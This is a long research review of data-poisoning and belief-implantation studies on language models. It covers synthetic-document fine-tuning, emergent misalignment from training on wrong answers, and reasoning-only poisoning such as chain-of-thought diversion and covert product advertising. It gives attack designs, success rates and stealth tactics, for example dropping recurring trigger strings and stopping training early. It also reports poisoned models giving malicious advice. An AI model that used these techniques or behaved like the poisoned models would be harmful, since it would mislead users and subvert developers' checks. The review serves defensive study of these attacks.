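Generality is whether the model applies the fact in tasks that aren't directly about it. For the cake claim, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, which needs a default temperature. They also asked about heat safety in commercial bakeries, and for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance, since hotter ovens should wear out sooner.

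An implanted fact is robust if the model keeps asserting it when challenged. In one test, the model received instructions saying that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, it had to find the errors in a text that recommended 450 °F. The hardest test was a four-turn debate in which a second language model pointed out contradictions and argued for the truth.

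The test of internal representation uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a statement is true from the numbers a model computes while processing it. The researchers trained the probe on general knowledge, then applied it to the planted fact and the original it replaced. The planted fact passed if the probe classified "450 °F" as true and "350 °F" as false.

For the first two tests, another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false world or the real one. The researchers excluded ambiguous answers from the scores.

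### Four classes of false fact

The study covered 24 false facts in four classes, from events the model could not have read about to claims that contradict basic science.

| Class | Example of a planted claim | Used in practical tasks | Held when challenged | Separable from true facts by a stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
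| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Yes | Yes | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Less often | Often not | Yes |

Events after the cutoff are a weak test of overwriting, because the model had no earlier knowledge to replace. The model also favoured many of these false claims before fine-tuning, since the researchers had picked surprising real events and the claims denied that they happened. The other three classes test overwriting better. The method usually worked on two of them, events before the cutoff and subtle falsehoods, even though the model had seen text that contradicted the claims.

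Egregiously false claims gave mixed results, sometimes within one model. The model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. In this model, training had added a false belief without removing the true one, and the wording of the request determined which one appeared.

For the stricter probe, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 more facts they had not planted. They trained the probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. It missed every false event after the cutoff and three of the five before it. The model may still believe a planted fact that the probe picks out, because the synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web text and the probe may have detected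 that difference. Detecting poison by reading planted facts from a model's activations is a separate problem.

### Comparison with prompting and weight editing

The researchers compared fine-tuning with two other methods. For prompting, a language model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions asserting the false fact, and the researchers used the one that worked best. The prompted model applied the fact in tasks and estimates much as the fine-tuned one did, but it often abandoned the fact when challenged.

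The prompted model also passed the ordinary probe test on most facts. A model can therefore pass this test on a claim and abandon the claim a moment later, so the test alone is weak evidence of firm belief.

AlphaEdit, the weight-editing method used, changes which object a model associates with a subject, for example replacing Paris with Rome as the capital of France. It did poorly on almost every test, often implanting one aspect of a story without the rest. Giving it more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help.

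The choice of facts put editing at a disadvantage. Editing works best on short sentences, so Slocum and colleagues had to cut multi-paragraph stories into single claims. A very short claim, such as that an amendment passed by 52% to 48%, lost its link to the rest of the story, while a longer one made the edit less precise. AlphaEdit might do better at changing a single simple fact, such as the capital of a country.

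### Longer reasoning and contrary evidence

Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken planted false beliefs in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. The researchers used six planted facts to test whether the model would detect a conflict with the rest of its knowledge. They told it to think critically and lengthened its reasoning in four ways, for instance by asking for up to 30 steps or by forcing an exact number of tokens. The model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one published example, it mentioned that 350 °F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450 °F.

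The model reasoned for at most 1,200 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, because beyond that it only repeated itself. Slocum and colleagues point out that training had also given the model little practice in questioning facts it was sure of. Future training might provide that practice.

Outside evidence reduced belief in the false facts more than reflection did. Belief fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the real facts. But a search result supporting the false version moved the original model, which had not been trained on the false facts, about as far in the other direction. Models' answers seem to follow the detailed sources they are given, whether those are right or wrong. A system that retrieves reliable documents before answering could therefore hide some of the damage without repairing the weights.

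### Belief or role-play

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a fine-tuned model was only role-playing. They compared it with a model that had not been fine-tuned on the documents but was told to pretend the false fact was true. In scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm, the pretending model gave far fewer false answers about events before the training cutoff and about subtle claims, while the fine-tuned model kept giving them.

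They also put a warning at the top of every training document, stating that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The warning weakened the egregious beliefs but had little or no effect on more plausible ones, even though the model could easily tell that such documents were untrustworthy when asked directly.

Only an instruction to pretend kept the model from learning the false facts. When the training conversations opened with a request to treat those facts as true, the model did not assert them later without that request. The researchers suspect that this training changes how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

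*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that planting a belief in a model does not make it easier to establish that the model holds one. The model may still be role-playing, or its answers may depend on context, and these doubts are stronger for implausible claims such as the inverse-cube law. This matters less to someone worried about poisoned data, because a model that recommends the wrong oven temperature in code, recipes and safety advice causes the same trouble whether or not it believes the temperature is right.

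### False texts in competition with true ones

Synthetic documents are all consistent with one another, but real collections usually contain true statements too. *Layer of Truth*, the study whose poisoned models explained why helium has atomic number 4 (it is 2), mixed true and false statements in fixed proportions. The researchers took 52 well-established facts and wrote a plausible false alternative for each, such as "ball" instead of "puck" for what ice-hockey players hit. They presented both versions in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, forums, social media and academic papers. Then they continued pre-training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on these texts alone.

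When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the planted answer in 5 to 9% of cases. At 50% false texts, they gave it in 27 to 33% of cases. At 90 or 100%, they gave it in more than 55%, and the largest model reached about 64%. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives the figure as above 55% for the whole range from 50 to 100% false texts. Vague or unusable answers stayed at roughly 25 to 35% throughout, so training had mostly replaced right answers with specific wrong ones.

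These percentages don't carry over to ordinary fine-tuning data. Here, 10% false statements meant nine true statements of the same fact for every false one, but most clean examples in a medical or coding dataset have nothing to do with the attacked fact.

The number of texts per fact is easier to compare. The training settings imply about 48,000 texts, or a little over 900 per fact. When all the texts were false, the models' preferences began to shift visibly after about 1,000 training steps, or 4,000 texts, which is fewer than 80 per fact. This is far fewer than the thousands of documents Slocum and colleagues needed, but the models here were much smaller and were trained on nothing else.

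Fluent justifications like the one about helium came from the first 300 steps of training. After more than 1,000 steps, the models still gave the false answers, but their justifications had turned into repeated text and fragments. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell steeply, and far more than after the same training on true texts. Heavy repetition in this study therefore damaged the models as well as replacing the facts, which makes the abstract's claim that overall performance did not suffer hard to accept.

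Questions in Russian produced fewer clear false answers and more ambiguous ones than questions in English, the language of the training texts. Slocum and colleagues found no such drop when they asked their model in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean about planted facts. The difference in model size or their wider range of documents may explain this.

### Effects on neighbouring beliefs

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a set of experiments posted on the forum LessWrong, tested how training a model on a false claim affects what else it takes to be true. The experimenter fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on synthetic documents for three false claims. One set gave bad instructions for baking cakes, one announced a new dwarf planet, and one claimed that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are. Probes then estimated, on a scale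 from 0 to 1, how true each model represented various statements to be.

The table shows the results for the larger model. Related statements are those that the false claim would make more likely, such as a change to school science courses after the discovery of a planet. The last column gives the difference between the average scores of plainly true and plainly false statements.

| Training data | Examples | Change in the planted claim | Change in related statements | Gap between true and false |
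|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.88 |
| Cake baking | 40,000 | +0.38 | −0.02 | 0.78 |
| Dwarf planet | 60,000 | +0.09 | −0.06 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics that varies by place | 80,000 | +0.54 | +0.16 | 0.67 |
| Travel-booking dialogues | 80,000 | – | – | 0.88 |
| Conversations with an assistant | 80,000 | – | – | 0.89 |
| Correct mathematics problems | 80,000 | – | – | 0.75 |

The planted claim's score rose each time, but scores for related statements rose only in the mathematics case. In the smaller model, however, scores for related statements rose for all three claims, by 0.05 to 0.27, but so did scores for some unrelated statements that should not have changed. Each set had 20 statements, so small changes are weak evidence.

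The post concludes that false facts in particular make a model distinguish less sharply between true and false. But the control with correct mathematics problems narrowed the gap by 0.13, nearly as much as the three false claims did on average (0.15), which weakens that conclusion. In the larger model, the gap also narrowed as the number of false documents rose, so the amount of unusual text may matter as much as whether it is false.

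### Facts supplied in the prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for every false fact or set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by the fact it assumed. They then put facts in the prompt that the model had not been trained on. They counted an answer as belief only if it agreed with the fact and did not cite the prompt as its source.

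On simple questions about test facts from the same generator as the training facts, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was lower, rising from about 0.16 after training on 100 facts to about 0.6 after 4,000.

Beliefs that came from a prompt gave way more easily than those from ordinary synthetic documents. In one test, the user asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative sources stated the opposite. Models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact kept to it more often than the model that got the fact from its prompt. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the fact without mentioning the prompt. This helped, but the model still kept to the fact less often than the models trained on documents. The training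 may only have taught it to stop mentioning the prompt.

A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed the supplied facts about 90% of the time. It did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases, so most of what looked like belief was the model openly following the prompt.

Models trained on documents about one false fact lost much of their ability to tell real people, places and things from invented ones, while the model trained with the prompt method kept most of it. Like the LessWrong experiments, this suggests that training on a lot of false text about one subject can disrupt how a model separates fact from fiction in general.

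### Thousands of wrong answers

All these methods surround a false claim with other text. Whether wrong answers alone succeed in large numbers depends on what counts as success.

Simply repeating a false claim in the training data can change a model's answer to a direct question about it, as Tian and Rizoiu showed with false capitals. It is still unclear whether training on many different wrong answers can change a model's answers across a whole subject, which was the aim of the fever experiment.

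*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) comes closest to testing this. It fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on different mixtures of correct and incorrect answers in coding, health, law and finance. The original model scored 96 to 100% and beat nearly every version trained on a significant amount of wrong data. When correct data were scarce, subtle errors made the model behave worse than obvious ones did. Training on many wrong answers can therefore lower accuracy across a subject, but this result doesn't separate the effect of a wrong conclusion from the effect of the text around it.

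Larger experiments have studied effects other than replacing a fact. Researchers found in 2025 that training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended this work from code to wrong answers. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and science, with a correct response, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question.

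Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the sets of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on the correct sets did not. A model trained on bad car advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. On average, subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, because the obviously wrong data more often led to absurd answers, which the researchers did not count as misaligned.

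The test had 44 questions and counted answers that showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts. It did not measure whether the model had learned false claims about cars, and a model can give malicious answers while still answering questions about brakes correctly. The wrong responses were also full advice, often with technical detail, so they were closer to rationale poisoning than to a changed answer letter.

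In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained another OpenAI model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning that rewarded inaccurate answers. The training signal was a single score, with no written examples to imitate, and the model still became broadly misaligned. This kind of spread therefore does not require written explanations in the training data.

They compared the model's internal activity before and after training and found a pattern associated with toxic characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the trained models behave better. Their proposed mechanism, which also differs from replacing one fact with another, is that thousands of wrong answers teach the model to play someone who gives bad answers. This might explain why poison aimed at one subject can also lower scores on others, although nobody has looked for the pattern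 in the fever models.

Studies disagree on how often fine-tuning on a narrow task causes broader misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that more than 40% of responses were misaligned after OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, was trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. The original model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with over 200 billion parameters. Differences in scoring and training length could explain much of the gap. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early usually avoided the broader misalignment while preserving over 90% of their performance on the task. An attacker who wants bad answers on only one subject would therefore have reason to stop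 training early.

### What the 125 examples lacked

The successful experiments repeated each false claim more often, in more varied texts and with more supporting detail. The most durable planted beliefs were plausible. Only some of these differences have been tested separately.

The evidence is clearest for repetition. Slocum and colleagues varied the number of synthetic documents from 500 to 40,000 and found that belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. By comparison, 125 wrong answers of five tokens each, seen three times, add up to fewer than 2,000 tokens of false content. They also kept the amount of training constant while reducing the number of different documents, so the model saw each one more often. For plausible facts, as few as 2,000 documents repeated about 20 times worked as well as 40,000 seen once, but for one egregious claim, using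 fewer documents reduced belief from 80% to 50%.

Model size probably doesn't explain the failure in the fever experiment. Synthetic documents taught false facts to models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and larger models learned them at least as readily as smaller ones.

The variety of the texts also affects how far a belief spreads. With the total fixed at 40,000 texts, the researchers compared paraphrases of a single description with documents from a growing number of writing prompts. Paraphrases did about as well on direct questions, but varied documents did much better on practical tasks and estimates. This fits the weak effect of the false capitals on the guessing game.

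Sutradhar and Roger also varied the number of documents per fact, using 40 training facts, and tested the model on other facts supplied in the prompt. The score for believing these facts without citing the prompt was 0.21 with one document per training fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. (Their text gives 0.08 for one document, but their table lists that as the untrained model's score.) This measures how well the habit of accepting facts carries over to new ones, so we can't infer from it how many texts it takes to replace a particular fact. They also found that adding terse question-and-answer examples did not raise belief. No published experiment seems to have varied the number of bare wrong answers per fact while holding everything else constant.

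Slocum and colleagues started with documents that were vague, contradicted the planned story and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent with the story, or making them state it more directly, substantially strengthened the model's belief in it. Making them more realistic helped much less, and attributing the claims to well-known institutions instead of invented ones made no difference.

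Conversations between a user and an assistant, the usual format of fine-tuning data, replaced a fact as effectively as documents did when the loss included both sides' words. The effect was weaker when the loss excluded the user's words, as developers normally have it do.

None of these comparisons removed the reasons while keeping the number of assertions the same. Reasons aren't needed to change a direct answer, but they might still help a claim spread or survive a challenge. The documents about cakes combined repetition, variety and argument, so their success can't be credited to the argument alone.

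Plausibility predicts whether a model adopts a false fact, though no one has varied plausibility independently. Across the 24 facts, the probability the original model assigned to the false answer accounted for about 60% of the variation in most measures of belief. But the facts also differed in subject, complexity and how often they appeared in the model's training data. A cleaner test would use documents that are identical except for the temperature they give for the same cake, ranging from slightly too hot to absurdly hot.

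Other results complicate the rule. In *Layer of Truth*, concrete and widely known facts shifted more than specialised ones. In the LessWrong experiments, the related statements that started with the most extreme scores moved furthest, usually towards the middle. Some of this is expected because a statement near 0 has more room to rise than one near 1, but unrelated statements did not show the pattern. Heavy training can evidently shift a strongly held fact a long way. But judging by the inverse-cube law, implausible claims seem not to hold up when the model is asked directly to check them.

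## Corrupting the reasoning while the final answer stays correct

In reasoning-only poisoning, each training example has a question, step-by-step reasoning (often called a chain of thought) and a final answer, and the attacker changes only the reasoning. Checking final answers against an answer key would find every wrong answer in the fever experiments, but it doesn't detect this attack because the final answers are still correct.

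### Why an attacker would leave the answer alone

Developers can check final answers automatically, by comparing a mathematics answer with a key or running code against tests. No such key exists for the reasoning, which often runs to between 4,000 and 20,000 tokens. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, add that even unpoisoned reasoning includes false starts, slips and abandoned methods, which developers keep because they can still be useful to learn from. For example, the quick way to find the expected sum of two dice is to add 3.5 and 3.5. Listing all 36 outcomes first is slower but harmless, and a malicious detour can look much the same.

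Keeping the final answers correct hides the poisoning but also works against it. The loss covers the answer as well as the reasoning, so part of each poisoned example trains the model to answer correctly. The attack works only if the corrupted reasoning carries over into the model's final answer. Two studies that share four researchers tested this and got very different results.

### Reasoning that drifts to another problem

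Foerster and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on s1K, a public set of 1,000 worked problems, plus their own poisoned examples. The reasoning in a poisoned example starts on one problem, switches after a few sentences to a different problem on the claim that the two are equivalent, and then solves that one. The example still ends with the correct answer to the original question. The attacked problem itself sets off the diversion, however the user words it, so no trigger phrase is needed.

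The main experiment used four problems in which the model had to find the last three digits of a product. The factorial problem multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to *x*, and the others multiply the first *x* Fibonacci, Lucas or Mersenne numbers. Some poisoned examples led from factorials to Fibonacci numbers, some from Fibonacci to Lucas numbers, and some from Lucas to Mersenne numbers. The researchers tested whether the model would chain these steps together, because if it did, no single example would reveal the whole route.

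They tested each model on 400 prompts, 100 per problem, with values of *x* that had not appeared in training. Reasoning counted as diverted only if it ended on a different problem, and an answer only if it was recognisably about a different problem. The poison shares below come from the paper's formula.

| Poisoned examples per link | Poison share (%) | Diverted reasoning (%) | Diverted answers (%) | Correct answers (%) |
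|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 73.0 |
| 20 | 5.7 | 10.3 | 3.3 | 67.0 |
| 30 | 8.3 | 23.8 | 5.5 | 67.3 |
| 40 | 10.7 | 30.8 | 4.5 | 66.0 |
| 50 | 13.0 | 58.0 | 11.8 | 67.5 |
| 60 | 15.3 | 57.5 | 13.0 | 66.8 |
| 70 | 17.4 | 63.8 | 14.0 | 68.0 |

Training on 70 examples per link, or 210 in all, diverted about 64% of the model's reasoning but only 14% of its answers. Two sets of programming problems showed the same pattern at lower rates, with 41% and 36% of the reasoning diverted and 9% and 8% of the answers. The chain mostly failed to form, with at most 3% of factorial prompts leading all the way to Mersenne numbers.

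The 64% figure comes from runs in which a short string of meaningless characters preceded the diverted reasoning in the poisoned examples. Without the string, the model diverted 50% of its reasoning and 12% of its answers. The lower figures are a better guide to a stealthy attack, because a reviewer could search for a strange string that keeps recurring.

The last column of the table may understate how much damage the poison did. The share of correct answers fell only from 73 to 68%. But the factorial and the Fibonacci product both end in 000 for every *x* from 15 upwards, so a model that solved the Fibonacci problem by mistake would often still give the right number for the factorial one.

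The model kept most of its general ability. Compared with a model fine-tuned the same way on clean data, the most heavily poisoned version scored slightly higher on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems (89.8% against 89.0%), and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (57.6% against 54.0%). It scored 10 points lower on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but that is a difference of three problems out of 30.

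In an earlier version, the reasoning asserted that two problems were equivalent but did not solve the second. Up to 40 such examples per pair had no effect. The model learned the diversion only from examples that showed the second problem's solution at length.

### Self-correction

Foerster and colleagues propose two causes for the low share of diverted answers. One is self-correction, in which the model detects the false link and returns to the original problem.

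The paper's direct evidence for this is thin. Of 680 outputs from a model trained with 70 examples per link, 17 openly discussed the mismatch. In one, the model went back and forth over whether the user meant factorials or Fibonacci numbers, considered a mistranslation from Chinese, and then solved the Fibonacci problem anyway. Other outputs mentioned the false link and ignored it, or drifted back without comment, but the paper gives no count of them.

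Self-correction during reasoning can't explain the gap between 64% and 14%, because the 64% already excludes reasoning that returned to the original problem. Such recovery may be why the 64% isn't higher, but the gap must arise after the reasoning ends.

Reasoning models can recover from bad steps when the damage is small. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight models on problems that all of them could solve. They inserted something harmful, such as a false mathematical fact or the start of an unrelated line of thought, at one point in a model's own correct reasoning and let the model continue eight times. In most cases, at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" became more frequent right after the insertion and returned to their usual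 level within about five sentences. Larger models generally recovered better, and recovery usually made the reasoning longer.

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues found much less recovery than von Recum and colleagues did. They started the model's reasoning with a passage about a different question, or with a flawed solution to the actual question. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% of its original value. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because von Recum and colleagues left the earlier reasoning sound, so the model could return to it.

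Yang and colleagues also read 30 outputs in which a 70-billion-parameter model got the right answer despite an irrelevant opening. The model recovered during its reasoning in 16 of them and only in the final response in 9. The other 5 were lucky guesses. But in both studies, the researchers inserted the bad text at test time. A poisoned model has learned to write the diversion itself, and may be less likely to correct it.

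### The gap between written reasoning and final answer

The other proposed cause is that the final answer may depend only loosely on the reasoning written above it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines a spurious reasoning chain as one whose steps look coherent but have no genuine causal connection to the question or the final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives a small example of this gap. A model wrongly calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 instead of 13, but a few lines later it adds 13, not the 16 it wrote, to the other two sides without mentioning the change.

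Foerster and colleagues suspect that the model tied the diversion to the special marker that starts its reasoning, and normal behaviour to the one that starts its answer. This is a hypothesis based on reading outputs, but they have better evidence for it than for self-correction. In many outputs, the model worked on the wrong problem up to the answer marker and on the right one after it. When an output contained extra markers by mistake, the model could switch problems at each one. When the poisoned examples also had the meaningless string at the start of the answer, the share of diverted answers rose from 14% to 19%.

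The most informative test changed some of the training answers. For the last of the three links, the training examples paired the diverted reasoning with a diverted answer, and the model then gave diverted answers on that link 84% of the time. On the two links where the training answers stayed correct, it gave diverted answers an average of 14% of the time, the same as before. The model could therefore carry a diversion through to the answer when its training examples did so.

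The next-token loss suggests why it otherwise didn't. For a question *q*, reasoning tokens *c*₁ to *c*_T and answer tokens *a*₁ to *a*_S, the loss is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ( cₜ | q, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁ ) − Σₛ log p_θ( aₛ | q, c₁, …, c_T, a₁, …, aₛ₋₁ )

with the first sum over t = 1, …, T and the second over s = 1, …, S. Lowering the first sum makes the diverted reasoning more likely. Lowering the second makes the correct answer to *q* more likely after diverted reasoning. The training run went through its data ten times, so the model saw 2,100 demonstrations that the answer should follow from the question whatever the reasoning had wandered into.

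Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that their poison should in principle teach the model to ignore the poisoned reasoning, so it is risky to generalize the result to other reasoning models. The model's answers may have depended only loosely on its reasoning from the start, or the poison may have weakened that dependence. To separate these explanations, one could insert the same diverted reasoning into a clean model and count how often its answer follows that reasoning.

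An attacker who is willing to corrupt the answer too avoids this conflict. In *ShadowCoT* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a trigger phrase switches on false reasoning that leads to a matching wrong answer. One model got up to 94.4% of triggered questions wrong, but poisoned data alone did not produce that figure, because the attack also manipulates the model's internal activity while it runs. *Unreal Thinking* (2026) likewise uses a trigger to switch on both false reasoning and a malicious output.

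### Carrying a habit from one subject to another

In Thought-Transfer, Chaudhari and colleagues also kept the correct answers, but the attacker's target is a kind of question that the dataset doesn't contain.

The paper states this as an optimisation problem. The attacker can rewrite the reasoning in a limited number of examples but can't change their questions or answers. The victim then trains a model on the whole dataset, and that model writes its own reasoning before responding to each target question. The attacker chooses the rewrites to maximise the expected attack success rate and, as a second objective, the same model's performance on standard tests. The attacker can't solve this exactly, because the paper assumes the attacker doesn't know the victim's model or training settings.

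Most runs used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model, and s1K, the dataset from the Foerster study. The researchers altered ten organic chemistry problems among its 1,000 examples. They used a language model to insert the planted content into reasoning that still solved the chemistry. One altered example compares the care needed to choose reagents with the care needed to protect research data online, then returns to the reaction.

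They tried three attacker goals. The first was to advertise either an invented chemistry textbook or NordVPN, a virtual private network (VPN) service. The second was to teach a false concept, either that only benzene-like molecules are aromatic, though other ring-shaped molecules are too, or that a VPN makes its user completely anonymous. The third was to make the model write unsafe code that loads an unverified software library with a name very similar to a standard one's, so that an attacker could later publish malicious code under that name. For this third goal, the researchers altered 200 of 20,000 programming examples, again 1%.

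| Planted behaviour | Subject of the altered examples | Subject of the test questions | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends an invented textbook | Organic chemistry | Chemistry study materials | 79 |
| Treats only benzene-like molecules as aromatic | Organic chemistry | Organic chemistry | 43 |
| Recommends NordVPN | Organic chemistry | Online privacy | 69 |
| Claims that a VPN gives complete anonymity | Organic chemistry | Online privacy | 22 |
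| Loads the unverified library | Mixed programming tasks | Code that collects data from websites | 98 |

Each test used 100 questions. The untouched model scored 0% on the first four behaviours. The textbook and aromaticity attacks also scored 0% on questions about other topics, so they were well targeted. The abstract reports success rates above 70%, which matches the results for the textbook and library attacks. The chemistry-to-privacy advertisement, the abstract's example, reached 69% in the main test, and the false concepts scored far below 70%.

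The altered chemistry reasoning also helps explain the transfer between subjects. The dataset contains no privacy questions, but this reasoning includes passages about online privacy that lead to NordVPN, and the loss covers those passages. A cruder version of the attack added a complete passage of reasoning about a privacy question to the end of the chemistry reasoning. The model therefore had practice in reasoning its way to the product, but had never seen a final response that recommended it. This suggests that the habit moved from the reasoning to the response more than from chemistry to privacy, though this is an inference. One way to check would be to name the product in the altered reasoning without ever mentioning privacy.

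The cruder version worked about as well for the textbook, at 78.7%, but less well for the false idea about aromaticity, at 34.3%. The advertisement persisted after further fine-tuning on clean data. The automatic filters tested missed most of the altered examples unless they also removed many clean ones.

### Better test scores

The poisoned dataset also looked worth using, which the attack requires. The table compares the untouched model with the two models poisoned for the privacy questions.

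| Model | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 78.0 | 39.4 | 20.0 |
| Poisoned to recommend NordVPN | 88.2 | 51.0 | 33.3 |
| Poisoned to overstate VPN anonymity | 88.2 | 45.5 | 33.3 |

Chaudhari and colleagues describe the gains as 10 to 15%, meaning percentage points. That range fits most of the table, but the second poisoned model gained only 6.1 points on GPQA. The gain on AIME is four problems out of 30.

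The poison probably didn't cause the improvement. The baseline is the model before any fine-tuning on s1K, and 990 of the 1,000 solutions in the poisoned version were clean, so training on the same dataset without the poison would presumably have improved the model just as much. Scores stayed stable as the poison share increased, which suggests that the poison doesn't cancel the improvement, and that is enough for the attacker.

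### Model size, poison share and reasoning length

The attack was repeated on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Training on the dataset lowered the two smallest models' scores on the standard tests, so a victim with a very small model would have little reason to keep the poisoned version. With 7 and 14 billion parameters, training improved the scores, and the attack also succeeded more often.

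The attack succeeded more often as the share of poisoned examples grew, from 0% with clean data to over 80% with 2% poisoned. Its success rate also rose with more passes over the data and levelled off after three or four passes, about when the test scores did. A developer who stopped training early to avoid the planted behaviour would therefore also lose some of the improvement in test scores.

To test the effect of reasoning length, the researchers limited how many tokens the model could use before answering. The advertisement succeeded about 80% of the time under every limit. The false concept's success rate fell by 12% as the limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, then recovered at 4,096 and above. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that the model corrects itself at first, but longer reasoning then brings the error back. The drop could also be chance, because with 100 test questions and a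 success rate near 40%, even 12 percentage points would be less than two standard errors.

Longer reasoning is therefore an unreliable defence. It had no effect on the advertisement, perhaps because the recommendation did not contradict anything else in the reasoning. It also did not consistently weaken the planted beliefs in the experiments on synthetic documents.

### Why the two attacks gave different results

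The amount of poison can't explain why Thought-Transfer did better, because it altered 1% of its dataset while the weaker attack altered up to 17%. Both attacks used the same s1K problems, and their models came from the same family but differed in size. Neither paper compares the two designs directly, so most of what follows is inference.

How much the reasoning can affect the final answer depends on the question. The last three digits of a factorial follow from the question alone, so a model can work them out again when it writes the answer, even after pages of reasoning about Fibonacci numbers. A request for privacy advice has many acceptable answers. The model may choose which products to mention while it reasons, and it then has no single correct answer to work out again when it writes the final response.

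The training examples also differ in how they affect the final answer. Foerster and colleagues tested their model on the same problems they had poisoned, and every poisoned example had shown it the correct answer to such a problem after diverted reasoning. In Thought-Transfer, no example paired a privacy question with a response that left the product out, so nothing in the poisoned data trained the model to drop the recommendation where the attacker wanted it.

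Adding a habit is also easier than replacing something the model knows. Thought-Transfer provides good evidence for this, because it used the same model and the same number of altered chemistry examples to insert advertisements and to teach false concepts. The advertisements succeeded 79% and 69% of the time, and the false concepts 43% and 22%. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that a false concept has to compete with correct information from pre-training. This agrees with Slocum and colleagues' finding that models adopt plausible falsehoods more readily.

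The result for code fits this explanation less well. The attack replaced a standard library, which a programming model should know well, with an unverified one, and still succeeded 98% of the time. However, it used 200 altered examples and had to change only one short name that always appears in the same kind of line, which is more like swapping one capital city for another than changing how a model understands aromaticity.

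The two studies define success differently. Thought-Transfer counts a response with five sound pieces of privacy advice and one mention of NordVPN as a full success. Foerster and colleagues counted only answers that abandoned the user's question altogether. If they had counted every output in which the reasoning ended on the wrong problem, their result would have been 64%, close to the 69% for NordVPN. The false concepts are a fairer match for the 14% of diverted answers, because in both cases the attacker needs the model to tell the user something wrong. Their rates of 22% and 43% are still higher, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the headline figures.

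## Why flawed reasoning in training data often does little harm

Xie and colleagues made a medical model worse at fever questions by training it on 125 wrong answers and false explanations. Several studies of mathematics and programming seem to contradict this result, because models trained on reasoning full of mistakes often improved. These studies examined which training examples are worth keeping, not what an attacker could do. Developers usually throw away every worked solution that ends in a wrong answer.

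An improved model may still score lower than one trained on sound reasoning, and that gap measures the harm that the flaws did.

### Wrong content and broken order

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 traces, which are long written solutions to mathematics problems. Another model had produced the traces, and all of them reached the right answer. They then fine-tuned the original model separately on altered versions of the traces.

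Some versions had false content but kept the steps in order. For these, the researchers replaced digits with random ones, removed keywords such as "wait", or used an equally large set of traces that ended in wrong answers. In other versions, they broke the order by deleting steps, replacing them with steps from other problems, or shuffling them. The scores below are averages over four mathematics tests.

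| Training data | Share altered (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | – | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 0 | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 100 | 63.1 |
| Random digits | 20 / 50 / 70 / 100 | 64.5 / 64.2 / 62.0 / 2.7 |
| Keywords removed | 20 / 50 / 100 | 62.3 / 65.9 / 63.0 |
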